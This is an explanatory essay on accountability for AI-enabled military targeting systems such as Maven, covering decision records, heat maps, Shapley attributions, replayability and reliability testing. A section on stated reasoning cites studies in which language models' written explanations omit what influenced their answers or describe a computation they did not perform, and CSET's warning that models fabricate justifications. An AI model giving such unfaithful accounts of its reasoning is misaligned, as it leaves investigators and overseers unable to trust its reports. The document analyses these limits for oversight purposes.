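# Whether democratic militaries can be accountable for AI systems whose reliability they cannot trace or explain

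## What does it mean for a democratic military to be accountable for an AI system?

Military targeting means choosing people and objects to attack, deciding how to attack them, and checking what the attack did. Armed forces have used computers for parts of this work for decades, and most of the older programs followed fixed rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its speed and fuel. The same numbers always produce the same answer, which anyone can check by hand. More recently, several armed forces, including those of democracies, have added machine-learning software, whose behaviour comes from patterns in large amounts of data instead of rules a programmer wrote. This software can pick out vehicles in drone video, combine reports from many sensors, rank possible targets and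 summarise intelligence for a commander.

Using AI makes it harder for a military to answer for its mistakes, because with many AI systems nobody, including the engineers, can give a checkable explanation of why the software flagged one truck and ignored the next. There may also be little evidence of how often a system errs in a particular war. Citizens of a democracy still expect somebody to answer when their armed forces kill the wrong people. Whether anybody can depends a good deal on what "answer" means.

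### Accountability as a relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountability" is often a synonym for openness or decent behaviour. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but his definition applies to armed forces with little adjustment.

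Each part of that definition excludes something that might otherwise pass for accountability. A ministry that comments on a strike only when it chooses to has no obligation to explain itself. A ministry that posts a thousand documents online is transparent, which Bovens considers a prerequisite for accountability, but no particular body has yet examined the documents or questioned anyone. If the actor could face no consequences whatever the forum concluded, Bovens would call the exercise a "non-committal provision of information". The consequences need only be possible, and they can include a minister's resignation or a ruined reputation as well as formal penalties. The forum does not have to impose them itself. An audit office, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it.

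Bovens also separates accountability from control. A rule that a human must approve every strike is a form of control, because it directs what people do beforehand. Accountability means that the person who approved a strike has to justify the approval to someone. The two are connected, since officers who expect hard questions afterward tend to behave differently.

In Bovens's scheme, the actor is always a person or an organisation. Software cannot be the actor because it has no duty to justify itself and nothing to lose. Being accountable for an AI system therefore means answering for having built, bought, approved or relied on it. Some philosophers argue, however, that certain machines leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly answer.

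### Who answers to whom

Bovens describes democratic government as a chain of delegation. Voters give power to representatives, who give much of it to ministers, who give much of that to officials. Each group answers to the one that gave it power. In a military version of this chain, the operator who passes on a software recommendation answers to a commander, the commander answers through superior officers to the defence minister, the minister answers to parliament, and members of parliament answer to the public at elections. In the United States, an elected president is also in the chain. Everyone between the operator and the public has two roles. The commander, for example, is a forum for the operator and an actor before the minister.

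Much of what anyone in the chain of accountability can report upward comes from the level below. If the operator cannot tell the commander why a building appeared on a list, the minister will probably be unable to tell parliament either.

Other forums are outside the chain of delegation. Courts can judge soldiers against detailed legal standards even though they delegate nothing to them. DCAF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Defence Sector* (2025), a briefing from a Geneva centre that works on the governance of security forces, lists audit units, ombudsman offices and independent commissions among the bodies that scrutinise defence. Coalition partners can also hold each other to account. Bovens mentions mutual accountability between bodies on an equal footing, which fits two allied states fairly well. A government that lent aircraft, bases or intelligence to an operation cannot dismiss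 its ally's generals, but it can demand an account of a strike and withdraw its support.

These forums want different things and judge by different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The forums face the opposite problem, that of many hands, because so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider struggles to work out who did what. AI increases the number of people involved. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that thousands of people helped label and prepare the data for the American Project Maven. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that people may now make some targeting decisions while they are still designing a system, such as what general types of target it should recognise. Someone who helped train a model to recognise rocket launchers may have influenced a strike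 years later without ever hearing of it.

Bovens sets out several ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the whole organisation liable, hold the person at the top responsible, blame every member alike, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Holding the person at the top responsible suits a military hierarchy and requires little work from the forum. Bovens considers individual judgement the most adequate morally, but it is also the most demanding, because the forum has to learn who saw what, who changed what and who approved.

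### From sensor to strike

What there is to learn depends on how a strike comes about. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides the process into six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance on targets, within limits that political leaders have approved.
2. Staff develop targets. They identify and locate each one and describe what it does for the enemy. A validation board with operations, intelligence and legal staff then checks it against the commander's aims and the law. Valid targets go on a target list; protected sites such as hospitals go on a no-strike list.
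3. Staff work out which weapons or other means would suit each target, and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander approves a prioritised list, which amounts to an order to engage.
5. Units plan and carry out the missions.
6. Staff assess the results, with a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties.

NATO uses the term "deliberate targeting" when staff take known targets through the targeting process in advance. Dynamic targeting covers targets that are found, or become urgent, during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. Staff may then have to develop and validate a target quickly, and speed is a large part of what AI offers.

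Blanchard and Bruun think AI so far does little to set a campaign's overall goals. They place its current and near-future uses in the later stages: finding and ranking targets, supporting the mission and assessing the damage. Suppose a drone films a truck beside a warehouse, and an image-detection model draws a box around the truck and labels it "rocket launcher". Data-fusion software links the label to a radio signal from the same street and a satellite picture from the day before. A scoring model ranks the truck above forty other objects, and the system issues a target nomination, a proposal for possible attack that nobody has yet approved. A language model then summarizes the file in a paragraph for the commander.

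Systems can also score people. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme that reportedly analysed mobile-phone records from Pakistan and gave individuals scores, with high scores marking suspected couriers for terrorist groups. The summary at the end of the process can also mislead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can present wrong information with confidence and even fabricate justifications. In the invented case, a doubtful label on a blurry image could reach the commander as an unqualified statement about a rocket launcher, with three other pieces of software between the image and the statement.

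### The Maven Smart System

The best-known system that combines these functions is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and command software. Palantir, an American data company, builds it. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts who had more drone footage than they could watch. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven shows intelligence from many sources on one map, and in 2024 the US command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box. In the same program, a user can select a target, compare nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, see how a recommendation algorithm ranks them, order the strike and watch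 the result. Language models let analysts ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US regional command uses the system, and CSIS adds that NATO allies do too. According to CSIS, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what they could have managed before Maven. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had drawn on more than 2,000. A forum therefore has fewer people to question, but each of them handled far more targets and may remember little about any one.

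CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That may be true, but CSIS gives figures only for speed, staff and scale, not error rates.

### Support for a decision, or the decision itself

Maven is a decision-support system, which means it is software that analyses data and gives people recommendations, in this case about the use of force, but does not itself release a weapon. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not involve AI, and landmines are sometimes included. Blanchard and Bruun stress that mistakes lead to harm differently in the two systems. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to an attack only if a person believes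 it and acts on it.

Requiring an officer to approve an AI system's recommendations means there is always somebody to call before the forum, but this only partly solves the accountability problem. An officer who had no means of judging a recommendation may have nothing useful to say about it.

A system can also change from one kind to the other. Blanchard and Bruun note that the American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the same hardware engages by itself. Rozouvan reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, after conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026, that users can automate parts of the software behind Maven to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. A person still decides in that arrangement,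 but much depends on a single tap of a screen.

### Traceability, explainability and reliability

People who call for "transparent" military AI usually want several things, which official principles often list together. DCAF, for example, worries that opaque systems hinder the ability "to trace and understand how decisions are made". Tracing a decision is different from understanding it, and neither shows that the system works well.

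Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which data, model version, settings and human actions led to an output. It depends on a decision record, which stores the inputs, model version, outputs and human actions behind one recommendation. Suppose an army uses a neural network to score every truck in a district from 0 to 100 as a possible launcher, and stores every image, software version and click. After a bad strike, an investigator can replay the sequence and get the same score of 87 for the same truck. But the investigator still cannot tell why the score was 87 rather than 20, and nobody has measured how often trucks with such scores turn out to be launchers.

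Explainability is the ability to say, in terms a person can check, why a system gave one output rather than another. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) describes methods that build a second, simpler model to imitate an opaque one, though the second model may not match what the original computed. A simple rule can be explained without a second model. Suppose a laptop at a field headquarters flags any truck that stops within 200 metres of a suspected arms depot after dark. Anyone can see why it flagged a given truck, but most of the flags are wrong because bakers and night-shift workers park there too. The laptop also deletes its list every morning, so the flags can't be traced later.

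Reliability is how often a system performs correctly under stated conditions of use. Nadibaidze and colleagues quote Frank Whitworth, then director of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, as claiming that Maven's models "meet or exceed" human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. A commander would still want to know in what terrain and weather they did so, and how hard the enemy was trying to hide. CSET notes that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. A commander might have an image model that labelled 98 of every 100 vehicles correctly in trials over the same terrain and with the same cameras as the planned mission. The model is a neural network that nobody can explain, running on a control station that stores nothing. The commander has a decent reason to rely on it, but after a mistake nobody can recover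 the image it processed or find out whether the operator overrode a warning.

Better logging would not help the baker, nor would a better accuracy score help the investigator. Different forums probably need different things. A commander with minutes to decide may care most about how often the system is right. A court trying one officer has to establish what was on that officer's screen. A parliament deciding whether to keep paying for the software, or an ally deciding whether to strike based on its output, might want something else. Forums also have unequal access. Marijan observes that militaries are more willing to help their own operators understand a system than to let outsiders evaluate it, so the forums furthest from the operation could well get the least. Which of the three does each forum need, and can it get it?

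## What can be traced and explained in an AI-assisted target recommendation?

A forum can obtain only the records that someone kept and the explanations that someone can produce. How much of either exists varies from one step of a recommendation to the next. The truck beside the warehouse can serve as an example again, with some invented detail. The drone films it at 14:02, and the image model labels it "rocket launcher" with a confidence of 0.81. Fusion software adds the radio signal and the satellite radar image, and the scoring model gives the truck 87 out of 100. The language model's paragraph describes it as a "probable rocket launcher", and an officer approves the nomination at 14:09.

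### From the camera to the approval

A record could hold all of the drone's video, along with the time, the drone's position and the camera settings. Optics explains everything at this stage, so the only issue is how much the military keeps. Video takes up a lot of storage, and the obvious way to save space is to keep the frame with the launcher box on it and delete the ten minutes before, which may show the driver unloading bread.

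For the detector, a record could hold the model version, its confidence in each possible label, and the threshold above which a detection appears on screen. If the software stores only the winning label, an investigator cannot learn that "crane truck" came second at 0.17. A list of the vehicle types and camera angles in the training images would also help. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested networks that identify vehicles in radar images. When the training images showed most vehicle types, but not all, from the test angle, the networks mislabelled most pictures of the remaining types as another type they had seen from that angle. A detector could mislabel a crane truck as a launcher in the same way. The usual explanation for a label is a heat map, a coloured overlay on the parts of the picture that raised the launcher score.

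Tracing gets harder at the fusion step, because the inputs come from many programs. *Data and Decision Traceability for SDA TAP Lab's Prototype Battle Management System* (Pratti, Bagchi and Latif, 2025) describes software for the US Space Systems Command that judges whether objects in orbit are hostile and recommends a response. More than 80 participants from companies, universities and government were contributing to the project, and the operator saw only the final recommendation. The paper proposes a common message format in which each program posts its output to a shared channel with a unique number, the time, the type of data and the numbers of the messages it used as inputs. An engineer can then work back from the recommendation to the sensors. In the truck's case, the fused entry would point to the launcher label, the radio intercept and the radar image. Whether anyone can explain the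 match depends on how the software made it. Anybody can check a rule such as "same street, within ten minutes", but a trained model that puts the chance of a match at 74% provides no such rule to check.

At the scoring step, a record should hold every input and the scores of the other forty objects, since an investigator will want to know what the truck was ranked against. *Brain API* (2026), which presents software for controlling AI agents, tries six auditor's questions on two kinds of record. An ordinary log, with one proposal and one verdict, was enough to answer two of them, while the fuller record was enough for all six. The developers chose the questions and built the winning system, so the perfect result means little. The ordinary log still has a real weakness, because two of the four questions it left open were about alternatives, which it never stored. The available explanations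 for a score are feature attribution, which divides the 87 points among the inputs, and counterfactuals, which describe what would have lowered it.

The language model's paragraph needs its own record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers of AI agents to log inputs, calls to other software, outputs and reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved documents. The record should also include the exact prompt. CSIS mentions a Maven tool that lets staff build language-model functions without writing code. If a unit used such a function for its target summaries and has edited it since the strike, the record needs the version used at the time. In the invented case, the summary turned 0.81 into "probable" and omitted the crane truck, and the available explanation for both changes is whatever reasoning the model wrote out.

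A record of the approval could show who approved the nomination, what was on the screen, which underlying files the officer opened and for how long. This step may happen far from a headquarters. Rozouvan describes trials in which a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that software which merges many analytical steps into one output can leave the user to judge only whether to rely on the system. If the record holds only a name and a time, nobody can check the officer's later answers against what was on the screen.

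The information people need also depends on how much time they have, which might be seven minutes for an officer and seven months for an investigator. In *Context is Everything*, Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025) compare underwater vehicles avoiding mines, whose operators need confidence levels immediately, with satellites avoiding collisions, where decisions take hours or days and a full audit is practical.

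Latif, Bagchi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI-enabled Space Battle Management System*, write that current battle management systems often have no mechanism for auditing decisions. Some of these researchers work for a company developing such a mechanism, so their claim calls for slight caution. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) compares logging formats from several fields, including the one for the space system. None of the formats combined all of the context and logic of a decision, links between systems, data quality, timing and human overrides. The sample message that Pratti and colleagues print has no field for the algorithm's version or the operator's actions.

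Frank Whitworth, who later vouched for Maven's models, at first worried about the system's record-keeping and about whether AI was skipping steps in the targeting process, according to the news site Hvylya's summary of Katrina Manson's reporting. CSIS's long description of Maven covers what users see and do, but not what the system stores.

### Why a full log may not be enough to replay a result

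An investigator may want to rerun the system with the warehouse blanked out, or without the radio signal, to see whether the truck still scores 87. That requires the same software in the same state, which a log alone does not preserve.

Developers retrain detectors as new images arrive, so the version used on the day of the strike survives only if somebody archives it. The language model may belong to a company that can withdraw it or lose the contract. CSIS reports that Maven's language functions have run on Anthropic's Claude. After a dispute with the company in 2026, the Pentagon required its vendors to remove Claude from products used in their Pentagon work, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase it out within six months. Investigators who started work after such a change could read an old summary but might be unable to run the model that generated it.

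Databases also change. For data from outside the system, the format in Pratti and colleagues' paper stores a link, the query and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the data. If a single character of the data changes, the code will almost certainly no longer match. An investigator could therefore prove that the radio database was different at 14:02, but could not recover the old entries without a saved copy.

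Language models add randomness. They write a word or part of a word at a time, normally choosing each by a weighted draw from a list of candidates. An engineer can set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the top candidate. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) explains that even this setting and a fixed random seed do not guarantee the same text every time, because computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can change its result. If a computer keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when it adds from the left, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 101 when it adds the two small numbers first.

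*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and that the size of the batch can affect the order of the sums. If "probable" and "possible" were almost tied, another analyst's query at the same moment could have changed which word the officer read. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that outputs generally varied more on four graphics processors than on two, and that more precise arithmetic largely solved the problem.

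Engineers can remove this kind of variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact replay of large models a "tractable engineering problem", and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems that produce bit-for-bit identical outputs on repeated runs, though with trade-offs. A military that wants exact replay has to set it up before the strike.

These problems get worse when there are several suppliers, since each may log its own component with its own clock and numbering. The Singapore Consensus makes whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping records coherent across organisations. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) discusses a similar group, the integrators who fit AI into military and political organisations. The paper is about decisions to go to war, but its observation that people tend to blame "design faults"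 or "user error" and overlook the integrators when something goes wrong also applies here. For example, if the radio database's clock ran half an hour fast, the fusion software could match the truck to a signal from before the truck arrived, even though neither the detector's developer nor the officer had done anything wrong.

To learn why the detector mistakes crane trucks for launchers, an investigator would need at least the training images and the labelling instructions, as well as a replay. Those records are easy to lose. *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence* (Kot, Nebe and Taddeo, 2025) finds that research on defence data has overlooked how militaries should collect, curate and give access to battlefield data.

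### Heat maps

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran an Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021, and several methods still used to explain neural networks date from those years or just before. Most are post-hoc, meaning that they are separate from the model and explain its output after it has been produced. The explanation may not match what the model computed.

Grad-CAM, from 2017, is a widely used method for making heat maps. An image network contains many grids of numbers, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how much the launcher score would rise if the values in each grid rose slightly, weights the grids accordingly, adds them up and stretches the result over the picture. The map is coarse. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), each cell covered 16 by 16 pixels, which was fine enough to locate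 a hand but not the edges of a finger. A truck filmed from high altitude might fill a few cells.

A heat map is hard to check because there is no known correct answer to compare it with. People can mark where the truck is, but *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that the evidence a model relies on is internal and may lie elsewhere in the picture. If the map highlights the warehouse, the map could be wrong, or it could accurately show that the detector is relying on the wrong part of the image.

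One way to test an explanation tool is to give a model a known clue and check whether the tool finds it. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a model on pictures in which a small marker in one corner gives away the answer. The model was right 98% of the time with the marker and 63% without it. The explanation tool Grad-CAM pointed to that corner even when the marker was absent, as a useful tool should. But unlike the textbook's readers, an investigator with one picture of a truck doesn't know where to look.

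Another test is to scramble the network's learned weights. If the map hardly changes, it can't be describing what the network learned. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that some popular methods failed this test in 2018. Grad-CAM passed it in the sign-language study. In another early test, researchers removed the pixels that various methods had marked as important and retrained the model. Several of the methods did little better than ranking pixels at random.

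Researchers also hide parts of the picture and measure how the model's confidence changes. On 200 sign-language images, a newer method drew neat maps around the fingers, but confidence fell by an average of 97.4% when the model was given only the marked area. The blurrier maps from ordinary Grad-CAM described the model better. That measure is open to doubt, and *SVD-Fusion CAM* leaves it out because other researchers found a flaw in it. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that a deliberately absurd map called Fake-CAM could beat leading methods on existing measures. Part of the problem is that the model may be reacting to the hole in the picture, since pictures with holes are unlike anything in its training data.

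Results also vary by task. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tested heat maps for a detector of AI-generated pictures and got a negative result, but notes that several methods beat a random baseline on pictures of ordinary objects. An army would have to compare heat maps with a random baseline on its own detector.

Hiding parts of the picture can still reveal a lot about a detector in general. Shaya trained networks on radar images in which a black square covered the vehicle. On a standard set of ten military vehicles, the networks named the hidden vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing, because the ground around each vehicle gave it away. This proves only that the background is informative, since a network trained on whole pictures might ignore it. An earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, tested reliance on the background more directly.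 When they blanked out the background for a classifier they had already trained, its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as low as when they hid the vehicle (27%). The blanking itself may have caused some of that drop. But in a newer collection of civilian vehicles, the background did mislead a network trained in simple scenes, which scored 22.8% in unfamiliar ones, compared with 30.8% for a network that saw only the vehicles.

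### Attributions and counterfactuals

Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs. The best-known version uses the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of a coalition among its members. Let $N$ be the set of inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the model's score when only the inputs in $S$ keep their real values. The share of input $i$ is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

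In words, add the inputs one at a time, note how much the score rises when $i$ joins, and average over every possible order.

Suppose the truck's score depends on two inputs, the launcher label and the radio match. The score is 20 with neither, 50 with only the label, 30 with only the radio match, and 87 with both. The label adds 30 points if it is added first and 57 if it is added second, an average of 43.5. The radio match adds 10 points if it is added first and 37 if it is added second, an average of 23.5. The two averages add up to 67, the difference between 20 and 87.

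Scoring the truck "with neither" input involves an unstated choice, however. The software has to replace a missing input with something, typically a value from some reference group of vehicles. Suppose that group is all the traffic in the district. If an analyst switches to the vehicles in a military depot, most of which look like launchers anyway, the four scores might become 40, 50, 70 and 87. The label would then get 13.5 points and the radio match 33.5. The radio match would replace the label as the main reason for the score, even though the truck and the model are the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many misleading attributions to unstated choices of this kind.

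When inputs tend to occur together, the explanation for a recommendation can change from one model to another. Launcher crews use radios, for example, so one model could rely mostly on signs of a launcher and an equally accurate one on radio signals. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful to the model, stable between comparable models and complete all at once. The "most important feature" changed between such models in 68% of 77 public datasets. An army that retrained its scoring model between a strike and the inquiry could get a different main reason for flagging the same truck.

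A Shapley score can even be zero for an input that matters to the result, as *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) shows with models constructed for the purpose. Exact scores also take a lot of computation because they require every combination of inputs, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes. Thirty inputs have more than a billion combinations, so software usually approximates the scores.

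Even an exact attribution doesn't explain where its inputs came from. It can show that 43.5 points came from the launcher label, but not whether that label was based on gravel in the image. Researchers can apply the same formula one step earlier, to regions of the image. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* for eight networks on the same ten military vehicles. In the network with the highest test accuracy, 98.19%, the background accounted for about 50% of the attribution, the vehicle for 27%, and the vehicle's radar shadow for the rest.

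A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the recommendation. For example, if the radio signal had come from 400 metres further away, the truck might have scored 62 and missed a cut-off of 70. Software finds counterfactuals by searching for small changes that alter the result. An investigator can check one by feeding the altered input to the model, which is a big advantage over a heat map, but only if the military kept the model. It is also easy to read too much into counterfactuals. There may be dozens for one truck, and the smallest change might be a few pixels that no human would notice. The radio example shows where the model's threshold lies, but not whether a radio signal on that street is good evidence of a launcher.

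### Stated reasoning and the inside of the model

Anyone can ask a language model why it wrote "probable", and many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such reasoning reveals what influenced the answer by adding hints to exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. Both models are now old. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews the later research, reports that how faithfully written reasoning reflects what produced the answer depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model.

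It also cites evidence that a model's working text may be more faithful than the answer users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about the same gap. A decision record that keeps the answer but drops the working text may therefore lose the more informative of the two.

METR, a research group that tests AI models, argued in 2025 that written reasoning can be highly informative despite such failures. If the summary about the truck cites a radio intercept that isn't in the file, an investigator has found an error whether or not the reasoning was faithful. But the investigator can't treat a sensible paragraph as proof that the recommendation had sensible grounds. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studies cases in which the answer was fixed inside the model before it wrote any reasoning.

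Interpretability research examines a model's computation directly instead of relying on its written account. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway for the rough size of the sum and another for the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school, a plausible explanation that didn't match its computation. The researchers showed this by altering the internal pathways and watching the answers change, which is much stronger evidence than a heat map. But their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

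Researchers have since moved toward checking explanations against models' internals more routinely. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) proposes a way to detect when a model's stated reasoning departs from its computation. These methods need access to the model's internals, which a military renting a commercial model may not have. They also examine one model at a time. The truck's nomination went through a detector, fusion software and a scoring model before it reached the language model, so a complete account of the language model would explain little beyond the wording of the summary.

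### What is out of reach and what nobody has built

Nobody can yet give a complete, checkable account of why a large image network gave this truck a score of 0.81, or guarantee that a language model's stated reasons were its actual ones. More storage would not change this, and a better heat-map tool probably wouldn't either, as long as there is no known correct explanation to check its output against. An investigator can still establish narrower facts, such as whether the network still labels the truck a launcher when the warehouse is removed from the image. In a dispute about one strike, such facts may be more useful than a complete account.

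A military could choose to keep most of the missing records. Ordinary technology can store the runner-up labels, the forty other scores, the prompt and the officer's screen. The military could also archive each model version and a dated copy of each database, though secrecy and storage would make this expensive. The language model's output can be reproduced exactly, though this makes the model somewhat slower. The scoring step can be transparent too. If the model adds up weighted inputs, each input's Shapley value is its weight times its difference from the average, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) sets out, and a clerk could check it by hand. A simple model might rank targets less well, and a military would have to measure how much less before deciding whether to use one.

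*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) notes that international regulations and standards require end-to-end traceability for vehicle software, but not for AI agents in robots and drones, power grids and communication networks. The paper predicts that the first such requirement for these agents will come only after an accident forces it.

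## How much reliability can testing show without an explanation?

An army can measure how often a system is wrong without knowing why. Its testers run the detector on vehicles they have already identified by other means and calculate the share it labels incorrectly. For the truck beside the warehouse, they would check what share of the objects the model labelled "rocket launcher" with a confidence near 0.81 really were launchers. If about 81% were, the model is well calibrated at that level, and the officer has some reason to trust the number even though nobody can explain it. That reason is stronger if the testers tried many objects and the trials closely resembled the war.

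### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a detector labels $n$ vehicles and gets every one right. Its true error rate, $p$, is probably not zero, since it might get the next vehicle wrong. If the trials are independent of each other, the chance of $n$ correct answers in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians commonly look for the error rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

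Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ trials without an error, testers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred trials without an error are therefore consistent with an error rate of 3%. To show that a detector makes at most one error in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error. If one error occurs, they need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim, and if two occur, they need about 6,300.

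The test is also hard to pass. A detector with an error rate of one in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without an error. To have a 90% chance, it would need an error rate of about one in 28,000. An army that wants to prove that a detector meets a modest standard must either buy one that is much better than the standard or test for much longer.

All of this assumes independent trials, and military test data often comes in clumps. A drone camera that records 30 frames a second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, perhaps all of the same truck. Suppose instead that testers film 30 vehicles on each of 100 flights. If the light and weather on a flight decide whether the detector gets all 30 right or all 30 wrong, the army has 100 trials rather than 3,000, and a clean run leaves room for an error rate of 3%. For cases in between, survey statisticians use a rough correction:

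$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of vehicles per flight and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on the same flight. With a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 vehicles count as about 440 independent ones, and the bound rises from one error in 1,000 to about one in 150.

### What "95% accuracy" means

Suppose a supplier truthfully advertises a launcher detector as 95% accurate, meaning that it flags 95% of real launchers (its sensitivity) and ignores 95% of everything else (its specificity). A drone then films 10,000 objects in a district where one in 100 is a launcher.

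Of the 100 launchers, the detector flags 95 and misses five. Of the 9,900 other objects, it wrongly flags 5%, or 495. The officer receives 590 alerts, of which 95 are right:

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16$$

Only about 16% of the alerts point to a launcher, even though the supplier's claim of 95% accuracy is true. An officer who takes that claim to mean that each alert has a 95% chance of being right overestimates the chance about sixfold.

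The 16% figure depends on how common launchers are. In a military column where every second vehicle is a launcher, 95% of the same detector's alerts would be right. In a city where one object in 1,000 is a launcher, fewer than 2% would be. A supplier who tests the detector on pictures of which half show launchers will therefore report a much higher figure than the detector would achieve over the city.

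Overall accuracy can mislead even more badly. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999% accurate and useless. In the invented district, software that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, which is higher than the detector's score. The guidebook recommends looking at precision, the share of alerts that are right, along with sensitivity. Engineers can usually raise one by changing the threshold for an alert, but doing so lowers the other. Choosing the threshold isn't a purely technical decision, because a missed launcher may kill the army's own soldiers and a false alarm may lead the army to kill a civilian.

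For 95% of alerts in the district to be right, a detector with the same sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.95%, or one false alarm for every 2,000 ordinary vehicles. To confirm that rate by the rule of three, testers would have to run the detector on about 6,000 ordinary vehicles without a false alarm.

A second check is an easier way to raise precision. If another source with the same 95% figures reviewed the 590 alerts, it would keep about 90 of the 95 real launchers and only 25 of the 495 false alarms, so about 78% of the remaining alerts would be right. But this holds only if the two sources make their mistakes independently. A second network trained on the same pictures, or an analyst looking at the same blurry still, may well be wrong about the same trucks. If the second check repeated all the detector's errors, precision would stay at 16%.

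### Why test results may not carry over to a war

The arithmetic so far assumes that the vehicles in the test are a fair sample of those in the war. Often they are not, a problem statisticians call distribution shift. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of Project Maven in 2026, described some severe cases to The Wire China. Maven's models had become good enough in the desert, but in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine, the models failed on snow and on tanks, and could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. Detection scores there fell to between 10% and 30%, then began to recover after the software companies retrained the models on new satellite pictures of Russian columns.

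The model's confidence score may not reveal such a failure. Defense One's report *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental program that looked for a surface-to-surface missile. It did well in perfect conditions, but after a subtle change it was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. Military Times quotes Major General Daniel Simpson as saying, "It was confidently wrong." An officer in that test would have been better off without the score, because it would have made wrong results look reliable.

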